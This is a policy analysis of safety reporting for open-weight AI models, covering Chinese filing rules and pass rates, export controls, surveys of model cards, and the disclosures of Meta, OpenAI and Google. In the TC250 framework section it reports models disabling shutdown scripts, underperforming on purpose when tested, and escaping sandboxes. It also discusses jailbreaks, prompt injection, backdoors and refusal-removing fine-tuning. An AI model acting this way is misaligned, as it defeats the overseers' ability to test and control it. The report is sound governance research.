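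There is a reasonable case for reporting to the state. A regulator can demand records that no company would willingly publish, such as the sources of its training data, and can read them without showing attackers where the safeguards are weak. It can also act on what it learns. A reader alarmed by a system card can only complain, whereas the Chinese government "certainly has the ability" to stop a company from releasing weights, according to *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026). But reporting protects people only if the regulator asks about the right dangers, and it gives no information to foreign users who download the model, such as a hospital in Brazil.

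### How filing works

The Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services have been in force since August 2023. They apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. If a service could shape public opinion or mobilise people, which in practice includes any public chatbot, the provider must carry out a security assessment and file the service with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator. The procedure runs roughly as follows:

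1. The provider assesses the service. It can do this itself or commission a third party, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026).
2. It submits the assessment and supporting documents to the CAC's office in its province, which passes the case to the national regulator.
3. If the regulator accepts the filing, the CAC adds the service to a public list with its name, the company and a filing number. The assessment stays private.
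4. After an important update to the model, the provider assesses it again.

The most detailed public guide to the assessment is a national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, in force since November 2025. The State Administration for Market Regulation published it as *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), and Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) has translated it. The "T" means the standard is recommended, not mandatory, but its introduction lists filing as one of its purposes. DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud and MiniMax helped draft it. CSET's translators doubt that regulators can enforce the stricter parts, because Chinese companies replace their models so quickly.

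Much of the assessment concerns training data. Providers must reject any source in which more than 5% of the content is illegal or "unhealthy". Assessors then check at least 4,000 items by hand for each type of data, such as text or images, and at least 96% must be acceptable. They also review data purchase contracts, the rules given to data labelers, and records of searches for backdoors (hidden triggers that make a model misbehave).

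For the model's answers, the standard lists 31 risks in five groups:

| Group | Number of risks | Examples | Minimum test questions per risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content against "socialist core values" | 8 | Subversion, separatism, promotion of terrorism, pornography | 50 |
| Discrimination | 9 | By ethnicity, belief, gender, age or health | 50 |
| Commercial violations | 5 | Breach of copyright, disclosure of trade secrets | 20 |
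| Violations of other people's rights | 7 | Defamation, invasion of privacy, harm to health | 20 |
| Failure in sensitive services | 2 | Grossly inaccurate or unhelpful answers in medicine or finance | 20 |

The provider builds banks of questions on these risks and updates them at least once a month. Assessors draw samples from the banks and apply fixed pass rates:

| Test | Minimum size of bank | Minimum sample | Result needed to pass |
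|---|---|---|---|
| Safety of answers | 2,000 | 1,000 judged by people and 1,000 by software | At least 90% safe |
| Questions the model should refuse | 500 | 300 | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | 500 | 300 | No more than 5% refused |

The security assessment includes a test of questions the model should answer, which discourages providers from trying to pass by having the model refuse everything. The question bank for this test must include questions about China's political system, history and ethnic groups.

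These pass rates apply to each test as a whole, so a chatbot could fail every question on one risk and still pass. If assessors ask 1,000 questions drawn at random from a bank of 2,000, the chatbot can give 100 unsafe answers and pass. If the bank has the minimum of 50 questions on terrorism and extremism, about 25 will be in the sample. The chatbot could fail all 25 and still pass, as long as it gave no more than 75 unsafe answers to the other questions. The refusal test is stricter, allowing 15 failures in 300, but a bank of 500 with the minimum of 20 questions on terrorism would put only about 12 in the sample, so the chatbot could fail all of those and still pass. Because the questions target known risks, the share of unsafe answers in ordinary use should be much lower than 10%.

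The 90% rate applies to the model's raw output, before any filtering. This makes the result relevant to open weights, because a person running a downloaded copy sees the raw output. However, the provider does not have to show that person the result. The standard requires some public disclosure, including the service's limitations and a summary of the models and algorithms it uses, but a company could meet that requirement without publishing any test scores.

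### What filing leaves out

Publishing weights does not clearly trigger filing. The standard defines a generative AI service as one that provides content to the public, and a provider as an organisation or individual that does so through an interactive interface, a programming interface or something similar. Weights posted on Hugging Face fit these definitions poorly. The Interim Measures also exempt organisations that develop AI without offering it to the public in mainland China. Chen Bing of Nankai University has proposed a future filing rule for basic open-source models, which suggests that filing is not routinely required for them now.

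A company like DeepSeek has to file because it runs a public chatbot in China, and the assessment covers the model behind the chatbot. A laboratory that only uploaded weights would probably not have to file, but another Chinese company that built a public app on those weights would have to file the app.

Downloading a model would also remove many of the standard's safeguards. Providers must screen what users type, suspend those who repeatedly enter forbidden material and employ staff to monitor the service. For models that run on a user's own device, the provider must send out security updates, keep safety logs and have users activate the service through official channels. The sections on model safety do not call for tampering tests, so the assessment measures the model as its developer trained it.

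The larger omission is severe harm. The 31 risks do not include help with building a biological weapon, help with a cyberattack, or a model escaping its operators' control. Assessors could mark an answer about making a pathogen as unsafe under the terrorism or national security headings, but that would show only whether the model had refused a question, not whether it could guide someone through the work after a few hours of fine-tuning. The Future of Life Institute, a US non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, concluded in its July 2026 index that no binding national rule in China covers these risks.

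The emphasis on content reflects the regulator's history. Carnegie Endowment (2023) described the CAC as the clear leader in Chinese AI rules but identified online content control as its core competence, and suggested that its lead might weaken as regulation moved on to other problems. A regulator experienced in censoring websites can judge whether a paragraph is defamatory, but it needs different staff and tests to judge whether a model gives real help to a virologist.

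### Tests without names

State-linked bodies also test models outside the filing system. In July 2025 the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research institute under the industry ministry, released safety evaluations of how 15 models write code. Two models came from DeepSeek, nine from Alibaba's Qwen family and four from Zhipu's GLM series. CAICT rated one model a controllable risk, three low risk, nine medium risk and two high risk. ChinAI reports that most of the published results were anonymous, so someone choosing among the models would struggle to find out which eleven were rated medium or high risk.

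CAICT also found that an unnamed Chinese reasoning model released in 2025 produced harmful content at a rate that rose by 200%, or tripled, when testers tried to induce it. Readers can learn little from this anonymous result, because a rise from 1% to 3% would be a very different problem from a rise from 20% to 60%. CAICT was more open about DeepSeek R1. In a joint test with the financial technology company Ant Group, it found that 6% of the model's reasoning processes touched on sensitive categories.

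Ding had earlier suspected CAICT of losing interest in severe risks. ChinAI's *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)* recounts that CAICT's first benchmark, in April 2024, covered subjects such as power-seeking by AI, while an update a year later dealt only with hallucination (invented facts). He later withdrew the criticism because he had overlooked the coding tests. CAICT invited companies to register models for a new round in the summer of 2026, with certificates and published results to follow. The tests are voluntary, so a developer that expects a bad result can decline to take part.

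CAICT's work weakens one argument for confidentiality. AISI named GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro when it published their hacking results, without giving attackers a method. CAICT could presumably name its two high-risk models the same way.

### The regulator's warnings

Chinese policy documents discuss severe risks much more fully than the filing standard does. The main series is the AI Safety Governance Framework, written by TC260, the national cybersecurity standards committee, under the CAC's guidance. TC260 issued it in September 2024 and revised it in September 2025 and September 2026. The frameworks are guidance, not law, but they influence later standards.

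Loss of control has become a more concrete worry with each version of TC260's framework. According to The Straits Times, the first version described a future AI that might obtain resources, copy itself and seek power. The second added the possibility of a sudden leap in intelligence and adopted "preventing loss of control" as a principle. *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) describes reported cases. Some models disabled shutdown scripts to keep working. Others noticed that they were being tested and deliberately did worse, or broke out of a test environment into real outside systems. The Standard's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reports that Wang Lihong, a senior CAC official, warned on 1 September about models that bypass sandboxes and attack production systems.

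The cases of deliberate underperformance are a problem for the CAC's procedure. If a model can recognise a test and behave better during it, its pass rate on a fixed bank of questions may be a poor guide to its behaviour elsewhere. TC260 acknowledges that such behaviour challenges the validity of safety evaluations.

The framework warns that AI lets people carry out complex cyberattacks by giving instructions in ordinary language. The 2025 version had already warned that extremists could use AI to acquire knowledge about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. Huang Li, a legal scholar, has proposed that China forbid the release of weights that could help someone find vulnerabilities in computer systems or work out how to synthesise the components of such weapons.

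Framework 3.0, written under the Chinese regulator's guidance, also contains both of the Western arguments about open weights. TC260 criticises closed models because outsiders can hardly audit safety mechanisms that the company has designed alone, and open models because people can remove, weaken or bypass their safeguards and no developer can repair every copy.

Developers do not yet have to pass tests based on these warnings. Wang Zhiwei, who heads a division at the CAC's data and technology centre, told state media that China urgently needs regular professional testing to find poisoned training data and backdoors in open-source components, and to measure the strength of safety guardrails. Work on such requirements is furthest along for AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision. Guidelines from May 2026 require developers to get better at detecting and blocking improper behaviour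 by agents, and The Standard reports that China has begun drafting a mandatory national standard for agent safety. If that standard includes tests for loss of control, the case for reporting to the state will be considerably stronger.

### Why Beijing allows open weights

The government could have stopped the releases of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 but did not, and Webster infers that officials did not consider them an unacceptable risk. Laboratory leaders at the World AI Conference in July 2026 said they had felt no official pressure to close their models, according to Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026). At the same conference, Xi Jinping encouraged open source and called for better measures against loss of control.

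*Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) attributes the policy partly to China's idea of security, which includes independence from foreign suppliers. A ministry or bank that holds the weights can run a model offline on secret data, and nobody abroad can cut off its access. Open releases also spread Chinese technology to developing countries and help domestic chip makers adapt their products to popular models.

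An engineer at Zhipu made a more direct argument about risk. He said that few people have the computing power to run the largest models at a scale that would threaten China, and that the United States, which does, already has better models. This argument is only partly convincing, because an attacker can rent hardware or use an outside host, and AISI's network tests were cheap to run. A criminal could also do serious damage to a hospital without threatening the Chinese state.

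Another possible reason, according to Webster, is that Chinese laboratories trail American ones, so officials may expect the Americans to encounter any new danger first, leaving China time to block a release. This could work if the danger became apparent quickly and publicly, but not if an American company kept it confidential, and it would do nothing about weights already in circulation.

Several Chinese scholars want stricter rules for stronger models. Chen proposed three tiers at a Supreme People's Court roundtable in May 2026. Basic open-source technology would require filing, frontier technology would need a security assessment and face export controls, and technology central to national security would generally stay closed. Cheung and Wang found that the idea was gaining support, including from a commentary account run by the state broadcaster, but it had not reached legislation by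 August.

### The export rules of autumn 2026

On 16 October 2026 the commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies to China's list of prohibited and restricted exports, 23 of them in AI. The commerce ministry said it wanted to prevent attacks on critical infrastructure and keep AI under human control, as The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) reports. For the core technology of large models, including weights, ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) sets out three thresholds. Exporters would need a licence if a model met any one of them:

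- It took at least 10²⁶ computing operations to train. ChinaTalk, citing Epoch AI, puts the largest Chinese training runs at about a fifth of that.
- It has at least 2 trillion parameters. Four Chinese models had passed this mark by 20 October, among them Kimi K3.
- It ranks in the world's top ten on a measure such as overall performance, usage or safety. A laboratory could therefore need a licence because its model was unusually safe.

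None of these thresholds measures what a model could do if misused, but other parts of the draft address misuse more directly. Companies could not export AI that generates malicious code capable of attacking critical infrastructure, and they would need a licence for certain tools that find software vulnerabilities, according to Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026).

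The draft is lenient toward open source. It would not cover technology already in the public domain, and the government has promised streamlined procedures, such as automatic licences, for exports involving open-source AI. ChinaTalk points out that this gives companies a reason to publish large models before the rules become final. Companies that rushed to do so would have less time for safety tests.

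One part has been in force since 16 October and requires exporters to register the listed technologies with the commerce ministry before exporting them. *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026), an analysis by the Beijing law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal, gives licensing model weights for use abroad as an example of what they must register. It is unclear whether posting weights under a licence open to everyone counts. The registration form includes a question about exports made without a contract, which ChinaTalk thinks may refer to open-source releases. On 20 November, Akin still described the scope of the requirement as unsettled. The requirement did not stop Moonshot AI from publishing the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November.

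Through registration, the ministry learns who will receive a technology and for what use. ChinaTalk's account of the form mentions no safety tests. Registration lets the state see earlier what is leaving the country, but the ministry would still need evidence from another source to know whether a model was dangerous.

### Where the three views disagree on facts

Heavier reporting makes sense only if developers can learn things before release that outsiders cannot easily find out afterwards. Lighter reporting relies on outsiders to test the models before someone misuses the weights. Reporting to the state can replace public reporting only if the state's assessment covers weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, but China's filing standard has no category for any of them. The effect of any new duty also depends on what developers already publish.

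## What surveys of release documents find

Nearly every popular open-weight model has a model card, but few developers publish tests for severe harm. Of ten leading open-weight developers in 2025, only OpenAI reported the results of tampering with its own model. These findings come from four surveys published in 2025 and 2026. The surveys counted different things, so their figures cannot be combined into a single score.

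### What model cards contain

*Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the 500 most-downloaded open-weight models on Hugging Face as of 11 January 2026. It recorded which documents came with each model and searched the cards for safety terms, using risk categories from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology.

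| Item | Models | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Model card of any kind | 498 | 99.6% |
| Explicit licence | 425 | 85.0% |
| Safety-specific fields | 376 | 75.2% |
| Acceptable-use policy | 106 | 21.2% |

The keyword search probably makes the cards look more informative than they are. It found terms related to chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear risks for 256 models, just over half. But it ignored context, so a card stating that nobody had tested for biological risks could score as well as one reporting a full evaluation. Chae and colleagues found that safety sections often give only general warnings, such as that the model may generate harmful content, without describing any tests or the conditions under which safeguards fail.

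Chae and colleagues found that 21.2% of the models in their sample had an acceptable-use policy. They did not count Alibaba's usage policy for Qwen because neither the model cards nor the licences refer to it. Counting it would raise the share to 40.4%, since Qwen models make up 19.2% of the sample. Leaving it out is reasonable because people who download a model are unlikely to follow rules they have never seen, but the lower figure understates how many of the models come from developers with a policy.

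Popular models were no better documented than less popular ones. Differences in downloads explained less than 1% of the variation in the number of safety terms. If users preferred well-documented models, or developers wrote more for larger audiences, models with more downloads should have had more safety terms. User demand alone is therefore unlikely to produce better safety reports.

The developer's identity was a better predictor of how many safety terms a card contained. Cards from Meta and Google tended to contain more and Qwen cards fewer, but the cards for DeepSeek, Mistral and gpt-oss models ranged from sparse to extensive.

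### Safeguards against tampering

Casper and colleagues studied fewer models but asked questions specific to open weights. From the organisations that had released a general-purpose model in 2025, they selected the ten with the most Hugging Face downloads as of 15 October that year, and chose each one's most popular 2025 model. They checked the technical reports and model cards for five kinds of safeguard and noted how much the developer had written about each.

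| Model | Developer | Country | Filtering training data for safety | Tampering tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss | OpenAI | US | Paragraph | Separate paper |
| Granite 3.3 | IBM | US | Dedicated section | No mention |
| Nemotron Nano | Nvidia | US | Paragraph | No mention |
| Phi-4 | Microsoft | US | Paragraph | No mention |
| Gemma 3 | Google | US | 1–3 sentences | No mention |
| Qwen3 | Alibaba | China | 1–3 sentences | No mention |
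| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | China | No mention | No mention |
| GLM-4.5 | Z.ai | China | No mention | No mention |
| LLaDA-8B | Renmin University group | China | No mention | No mention |
| EXAONE Deep | LG AI Research | South Korea | No mention | No mention |

None of the ten developers mentioned the other three safeguards, which were staged release, provenance methods for tracing a model and its modified copies, and training the model to resist tampering.

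Casper and colleagues also checked six image and video models that other researchers had linked to deepfakes. Only the reports for Alibaba's Wan and for FLUX, from the German company Black Forest Labs, mentioned filtering training data for safety.

The table measures how much developers wrote, and Casper and colleagues warn against using it as a scorecard. IBM's dedicated section on filtering does not show that its filtering worked better than Google's. Some of the entries on filtering describe later stages of training, though dangerous knowledge is best kept out at the start. The survey also did not count safeguards that are not specific to open weights, such as the separate models that Alibaba, IBM and Nvidia have released to screen for harmful content.

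### Tests for severe harm

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, covers nine companies and uses evidence up to 3 June. The institute's staff gathered public documents and sent the companies a questionnaire. Seven outside experts then graded the companies in six areas. The area closest to safety documentation is risk assessment, which covers evaluations of dangerous capabilities, how hard testers tried to bring out a model's full abilities, and checks by outsiders.

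The table below shows which companies had reported tests of their flagship model in three fields, and whether its weights were public.

| Company and model | Public weights | Biology | Cyber | Automating AI research | Risk-assessment grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.7 | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | C+ |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.5 | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | C+ |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 3.1 Pro | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | C+ |
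| Meta, Muse Spark | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | D+ |
| xAI, Grok 4.1 | No | Yes | Yes | No mention | D- |
| Alibaba, Qwen 3.5 Max | No | No mention | No mention | No mention | F |
| DeepSeek, V4 | Yes | No mention | No mention | No mention | F |
| Z.ai, GLM-5 | Yes | No details | Benchmark score only | No mention | F |
| Mistral, Large 3 | Yes | No mention | No mention | No mention | F |

The index seems inconsistent about Meta. Its comparison of fine-tuning protections lists Muse Spark's weights as closed, but a table on user privacy appears to list Meta's frontier weights as available for private hosting. Listing them as unavailable would be more accurate for June, because Meta did not publish Muse Spark Open until October.

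Z.ai's entries show that whether a test result counts as risk assessment can depend on how the developer presents it. The company said it had released the same version of GLM-5 that it used in its final round of safety evaluations, but gave no details of those evaluations. Its technical report also gives a score of 43.2% on CyberGym, a benchmark that tests whether a model can find vulnerabilities in real open-source software. The Future of Life Institute did not consider this score part of a risk assessment, though it listed the same benchmark among Anthropic's cyber evaluations. Anthropic had used CyberGym alongside other tests to reach a conclusion about risk, whereas Z.ai gave only the score.

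Z.ai also told the institute that it had not commissioned any outside testing before release. The institute found no public mention of such testing by DeepSeek, Alibaba or Mistral. None of the nine companies, including the three with the best grades, had reported a controlled trial of how much its indexed model helps people cause harm, or an independent review of its own safety evaluations.

The grades involve a lot of judgement. Each expert decided how much weight to give each indicator, and the institute averaged the results. The choice of indicators also reflects the institute's aims. One information-sharing indicator, for example, is whether a company has endorsed a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence. That indicator does not affect the risk-assessment grades, but it is a reason to rely more on the table's entries than on a company's overall score.

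### Missing documents and missing tests

The institute's grading scale reserves F for companies with "no credible assessment". A company that tested its model thoroughly and published nothing could therefore get the same grade as one that did no testing. The institute acknowledges that it often cannot tell poor transparency from poor practice, and that it has to assume that companies' official reports are truthful.

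A survey can miss something that a company has disclosed about its training data. Casper and colleagues found no mention of safety filtering in the documents for DeepSeek's R1. But the *DeepSeek Transparency Report*, from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models, quotes the company describing filters that remove hate speech, pornography and violence from its data. The two surveys probably drew on different documents. DeepSeek's description does not mention biological or hacking material, so it gives little information about filtering for severe harms.

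The DeepSeek report is part of a wider survey, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), which scores companies out of 100, with each point requiring a specific disclosure. Stanford CRFM gave DeepSeek one point for naming its filtering methods and another for explaining their purpose, but none for explaining how it applied them. The first fifteen points all concern training data, and DeepSeek earned four of them.

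The average score across all companies fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. The drop does not prove that any particular company became more secretive, because an average can also fall when a survey covers different companies or its questions get harder. The Stanford researchers found that companies tended to disclose evaluations of risks, but disclosed less about their methods, the involvement of third parties and whether others could reproduce the results. Five members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, ranked in the middle. The researchers suggest that large companies want to avoid a very low score but have little incentive to be highly transparent.

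Some companies with thin documents have done safety work. The Future of Life Institute's index includes results from two Stanford benchmarks of how models handle harmful requests, covering eight of the nine companies. Alibaba's Qwen3.6-Max-Preview scored highest on HELM Safety, with 0.98 out of 1, and Z.ai's GLM 5.1 scored highest on AIR-Bench, with 0.94. Mistral Large 3 came last on both, with 0.67 and 0.40. The benchmarks tested the models as released, not after tampering.

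### Open weights, country or company

Whether a developer publishes a model's weights does not determine how much safety documentation it releases. All three models with public weights in the Future of Life Institute's index received an F for risk assessment, but Alibaba reported just as little about Qwen 3.5 Max, whose weights it did not release. OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss along with a paper on tampering.

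The developer's country predicts safety reporting better than openness does. All five American companies in the index reported some biological and cyber testing and had published safety frameworks. The other four companies gave no usable account of either kind of testing and had not published frameworks. This comparison cannot fully separate country from openness, because the index includes no American model with public weights. The ten models that Casper and colleagues studied are more helpful here because all of them are open. All five American developers in that group mentioned filtering training data for safety, compared with one of the other five.

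Some companies outside China also disclose little about safety. France's Mistral reported no tests in any of the three fields, and South Korea's LG mentioned none of the five safeguards. Mistral's overall score in the index, 0.33 on a scale where an A is worth 4, was lower than DeepSeek's 0.47, Alibaba's 0.87 and Z.ai's 0.88. Chinese regulation may help explain why Chinese companies publish little, but it cannot explain why Mistral reported no tests.

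Documentation varies widely among American companies. Meta and xAI both kept their indexed models closed. Meta reported tests in all three fields and stated the level of risk it had found under its safety framework. xAI reported biological and cyber results but assigned no risk level and published nothing on automating AI research. One of the institute's reviewers wrote of "gaping holes" in xAI's assessment. In the survey of open models, only one of the five American developers had reported tampering tests.

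A developer's country therefore seems to predict whether it publishes anything about severe harm, while how much it publishes depends on the company. The evidence is limited, since the two surveys together cover only fourteen developers, five of which appear in both.

Differences in ability and resources may also help explain why some companies report less. The institute kept DeepSeek in the index even though DeepSeek had no top-ten model when the companies were selected. But ability cannot be the whole explanation, since AISI found that DeepSeek's V4-Pro and Z.ai's GLM-5.2 were only months behind closed models at hacking. A lack of money also cannot explain why Alibaba reported so little.

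Comparing open and closed models from the same company would be more informative. Google reported tests in all three fields for the closed Gemini 3.1 Pro, but for the open Gemma 3 it wrote only a few sentences on data filtering and reported no tampering tests. Google may document its open models less thoroughly, but the difference could also arise because Gemma 3 is an older, less capable model and the two surveys looked for different things. Meta's Muse Spark Open and its closed Muse Wonder may soon allow a better comparison.

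## What American developers publish with open weights

Meta, OpenAI and Google each publish the weights of some models and keep others closed, so their documents show how the same company treats each kind of release. Meta and Google have written much less about severe risks for their open models than for their closed ones. OpenAI's documents for gpt-oss are closer to those for its closed models and also cover tampering. Each company's open model is weaker than its best closed one, which justifies some of the difference.

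### Llama: from trials on people to a single page

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, which Meta published when it released Llama 3.1 405B in July 2024, describes two uplift studies, which compare what people achieve with and without a model's help.

For the cyber study, Meta recruited 62 of its own staff, half of them experienced in offensive security. Each person tried one hacking challenge with only the internet, then another of similar difficulty with the internet and Llama 3. Neither the novices nor the experts did significantly better with the model. In the chemical and biological study, teams of two spent six hours planning a fictitious attack, from acquiring the agent to delivering it. Some teams had only the internet, while others also had Llama 3 with search and coding tools. Specialists judged the plans, and Meta again found no significant uplift.

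With 31 novices and 31 experts, the cyber study may have been too small to detect a modest benefit. Practice on the first challenge should have made the second easier, though, so the task order would have exaggerated any help from the model. Meta did not report repeating either study with a version of the model fine-tuned for harm. Still, both were experiments on people, which measure a model's practical help more directly than benchmark scores do.

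Transformer's *Meta’s AI ‘safeguards’ are an elaborate fiction* cites Meta's finding that Llama 3 complied with clearly malicious prompts up to 26% of the time and could automate moderately persuasive phishing. Meta's researchers expected anyone deploying the model to add guardrails. Transformer dismisses this expectation as wishful thinking because Meta's safety filter is an optional download.

Meta published much less about severe risks with Llama 4 in April 2025. The Future of Life Institute compared the documents for leading models that year, including two closed models from companies that also publish open weights.

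| Model | Public weights | Pages in card | Pages on frontier risks | Numerical results for biology and cyber |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 (card shared with o4-mini) | No | 31.5 | 16 | Yes |
| Google Gemini 2.5 Pro | No | 17 | 8 | Yes |
| Meta Llama 4 Maverick | Yes | 14.5 | 1 | No |

The documents differ as much in content as in length, though page counts are a crude measure, particularly because Meta's card is a web page. Meta said experts had tested whether Llama 4 could help with chemical, biological and other weapons, but it did not describe the tests or give results. It also said it had evaluated whether the model could automate cyberattacks and exploit vulnerabilities, again without giving results. The institute found nothing from Meta on automating AI research or on deception.

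### Muse Glimmer and the closed Muse Spark

Meta returned to releasing open-weight models in August 2026 with Muse Glimmer, which is small enough to run on a laptop. Meta distilled it from the closed Muse Spark and released it under the Apache 2.0 licence, which does not restrict what people use it for. The model card, *Muse Glimmer 30B GGUF*, is a clear improvement on Llama 4's. It gives numerical results, including some unflattering ones, and compares them with rivals'. In a test of prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads, 28.4% of attacks succeeded against Glimmer, compared with 25.6% against Google's Gemma 4.

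Glimmer does not count as "Frontier AI" under Meta's safety framework because it is generally less capable than Muse Spark. Meta assessed it anyway and rated its risk "moderate or lower" in three areas: chemistry and biology, cyber, and loss of control. Only the rating for chemistry and biology came from tests of Glimmer itself. These are the published scores:

| Benchmark | Muse Glimmer | Gemma 4 31B | Qwen3.6 27B | Kimi K3 |
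|---|---|---|---|---|
| MBCT (molecular biology) | 41.5% | 50.6% | 45.9% | 58.9% |
| HPCT (human pathogens) | 52.3% | 54.0% | 48.7% | 59.6% |
| VCT (virology troubleshooting) | 37.0% | 43.5% | 33.7% | 48.0% |
| WMDP, biology (hazardous knowledge) | 86.5% | 85.9% | 84.8% | 89.1% |
| WMDP, chemistry (hazardous knowledge) | 75.2% | 80.5% | 74.8% | 84.2% |
| ProtocolQA (laboratory protocols) | 80.2% | 75.8% | 69.1% | 81.9% |

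Meta concluded that Glimmer was unlikely to enable new threats because it was about as capable as other models of its size and less capable than larger open-weight models. This is a marginal-risk argument, with Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, as the baseline. Glimmer is well behind Kimi K3 in molecular biology, but only 1.7 points behind on laboratory protocols. Meta also ran tests based on the obstacles that usually stop real attackers, but the card gives only the resulting rating and refers readers to Muse Spark's report for the method.

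Comparing a model with other models does not show how dangerous it is in absolute terms. Expert virologists averaged about 22% on the virology test, its designers reported in 2025, so Glimmer's 37% looks high if Meta ran the test the same way. Answering questions is much easier than making a virus, but readers need the human score to interpret the model's. OpenAI included human baselines for biology in the o3 card.

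Meta inferred Glimmer's other two ratings, for cyber and loss of control, from Muse Spark 1.0, which had received "moderate or lower" on both. Glimmer is broadly weaker, so this is a reasonable first guess. However, Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* found the remaining risk acceptable specifically for deployment inside the Meta AI product. If Muse Spark's ratings depended partly on that product's filters, they do not carry over to weights that people run without filters. Cost is a weak excuse for not running the cyber tests, since Meta already had a set of them and AISI's were cheap to run.

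The card doesn't describe any tampering tests or mention removing hazardous material from the training data. The mitigations it lists are examples of safe behaviour, reinforcement learning that penalises policy violations, and training in handling private information. Glimmer's score of 86.5% on hazardous biology suggests that much of the relevant knowledge is in the weights, where an attacker who removes the refusals could access it.

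Meta tests and documents the safety of its closed models more fully. In *Scaling how we build test advanced AI*, it promises reports that explain its risk assessments, results, reasons for deployment and remaining limitations. The *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety & Preparedness Report* separately covers a mode of the closed model Muse Spark in which several copies work on a problem together. Meta evaluated this mode in all three areas of severe risk and found that it stayed within the same risk thresholds as the ordinary model. This testing was wider than Meta's testing of the open model, whose weights it could not recall.

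### Muse Spark Open

Glimmer is a much weaker model than Muse Spark, so comparing the two is somewhat unfair. Muse Spark Open is a better comparison. According to Fortune's *Meta brandishes open source AI models again* (2026), Meta announced in August that it would publish the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, and Muse Spark Open followed in October.

Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report*, which runs to more than 110 pages, did not rule out "high risk" in chemistry and biology or in cyber before mitigations. Developers can lower a closed model's risk with filters and account monitoring, but not the risk of a model that people have downloaded. Unless the later version was less capable in these areas, Meta had to reduce the risk within the weights or show that it was acceptable without those protections.

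Mint's *Meta wants to challenge China’s AI dominance* (2026) reports that Meta gave the open version extra safety training because people can modify it and run it themselves. That training should help against people who use the model as shipped, but readers also need dangerous-capability scores from a tampered version. The evaluation report Meta promised at the release would be the natural place for them.

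### OpenAI's gpt-oss card

OpenAI released gpt-oss in August 2025 with a model card and its paper on worst-case fine-tuning. The card covers refusals, jailbreaks (prompts written to get around refusals), invented facts, social bias, and whether the models follow the deploying business's instructions when a user tries to override them. In OpenAI's tests, the open models resisted jailbreaks about as well as its closed o4-mini, but were worse at following the business's instructions and avoiding invented facts.

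OpenAI assessed severe harm in the same three categories it uses for its closed models: biology and chemistry, cyber, and AI self-improvement. It tested the larger model in all three, although it was smaller than OpenAI's flagship, and found that the released version was below its "High" threshold in each.

OpenAI also specified what it was leaving to others. It called the document a model card rather than a system card because other developers would build the systems that ran gpt-oss. It warned that some of those developers would need extra safeguards to match the protection in its own products. It had also chosen not to train the model to keep forbidden content out of its visible reasoning, because that might teach it to hide its intentions. Developers should therefore filter that reasoning before showing it to users. Meta's advice for Glimmer, to add guardrails "as required or appropriate",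 gives a small company much less guidance.

In October 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, open-weight models that classify content according to a policy the user writes. It published a technical report with safety results but did not repeat the worst-case study, reasoning that the earlier estimate still applied because the new models were fine-tuned from gpt-oss without additional biological or cyber data. Meta made a similar inference about Glimmer, but OpenAI's has a firmer basis because OpenAI had already tested the parent model after deliberately making it more dangerous.

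### Google's Gemma and Nvidia's Nemotron

Google released its open-weight Gemma 3 and its closed Gemini 2.5 Pro within weeks of each other in early 2025. It tested Gemma 3's knowledge of biological, radiological and nuclear risks with multiple-choice questions and ran a separate test of chemical hazards. Google reported in a short passage that the model's knowledge was low. For Gemini, it added open-ended assessments led by experts in these fields, according to the Future of Life Institute. It also used dozens of hacking challenges and twelve deception-related evaluations, which tested whether the model could evade oversight and reason about its own situation.

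The lighter testing was defensible if Gemma 3 knew little about these subjects, because there is little reason to give a hard test to a model that fails an easy one. But multiple-choice questions show less about how much practical help a model can give than a long exchange with an expert does, and they do not show what the model could learn if someone fine-tuned it on the missing material.

Meta's card for Glimmer includes dangerous-capability scores for Google's newer Gemma 4, which beat Glimmer on four of the six tests. Meta could run these tests without Google's help because Gemma's weights are public, which supports the argument that outsiders can check open models for themselves. Meta published the scores to put its own model in context and drew no conclusion about whether Google should have released Gemma 4.

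Unlike OpenAI and Meta, Nvidia has published much of the training data for its recent Nemotron models. Researchers can search that data for hazardous material instead of relying on a developer's short description of how it was filtered.

### How much capability explains

Developers choose which models to open, so the pairs of open and closed models are never evenly matched. According to Kitson, Meta's Alexandr Wang said the company generally keeps its most advanced technology closed for security and performance reasons. The resulting gap in ability can be large. In August 2026, the open Glimmer scored 35 on a general index of ability and the closed Muse Spark 1.2 scored 57, according to Artificial Analysis' *Muse Glimmer* (2026).

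The 22-point capability gap justifies a shorter report on Glimmer, and probably fewer expert tests. It does not explain why Meta omitted tampering tests, which matter more for Glimmer than for a model whose weights Meta keeps. Capability also cannot fully explain Llama 4's thin card, since Llama 4 was Meta's leading model at the time. If these companies had matched their reporting to the irreversibility of releasing weights, a weaker open model might still have had a shorter document, but with more on what happens after someone modifies the model, which only OpenAI provided.

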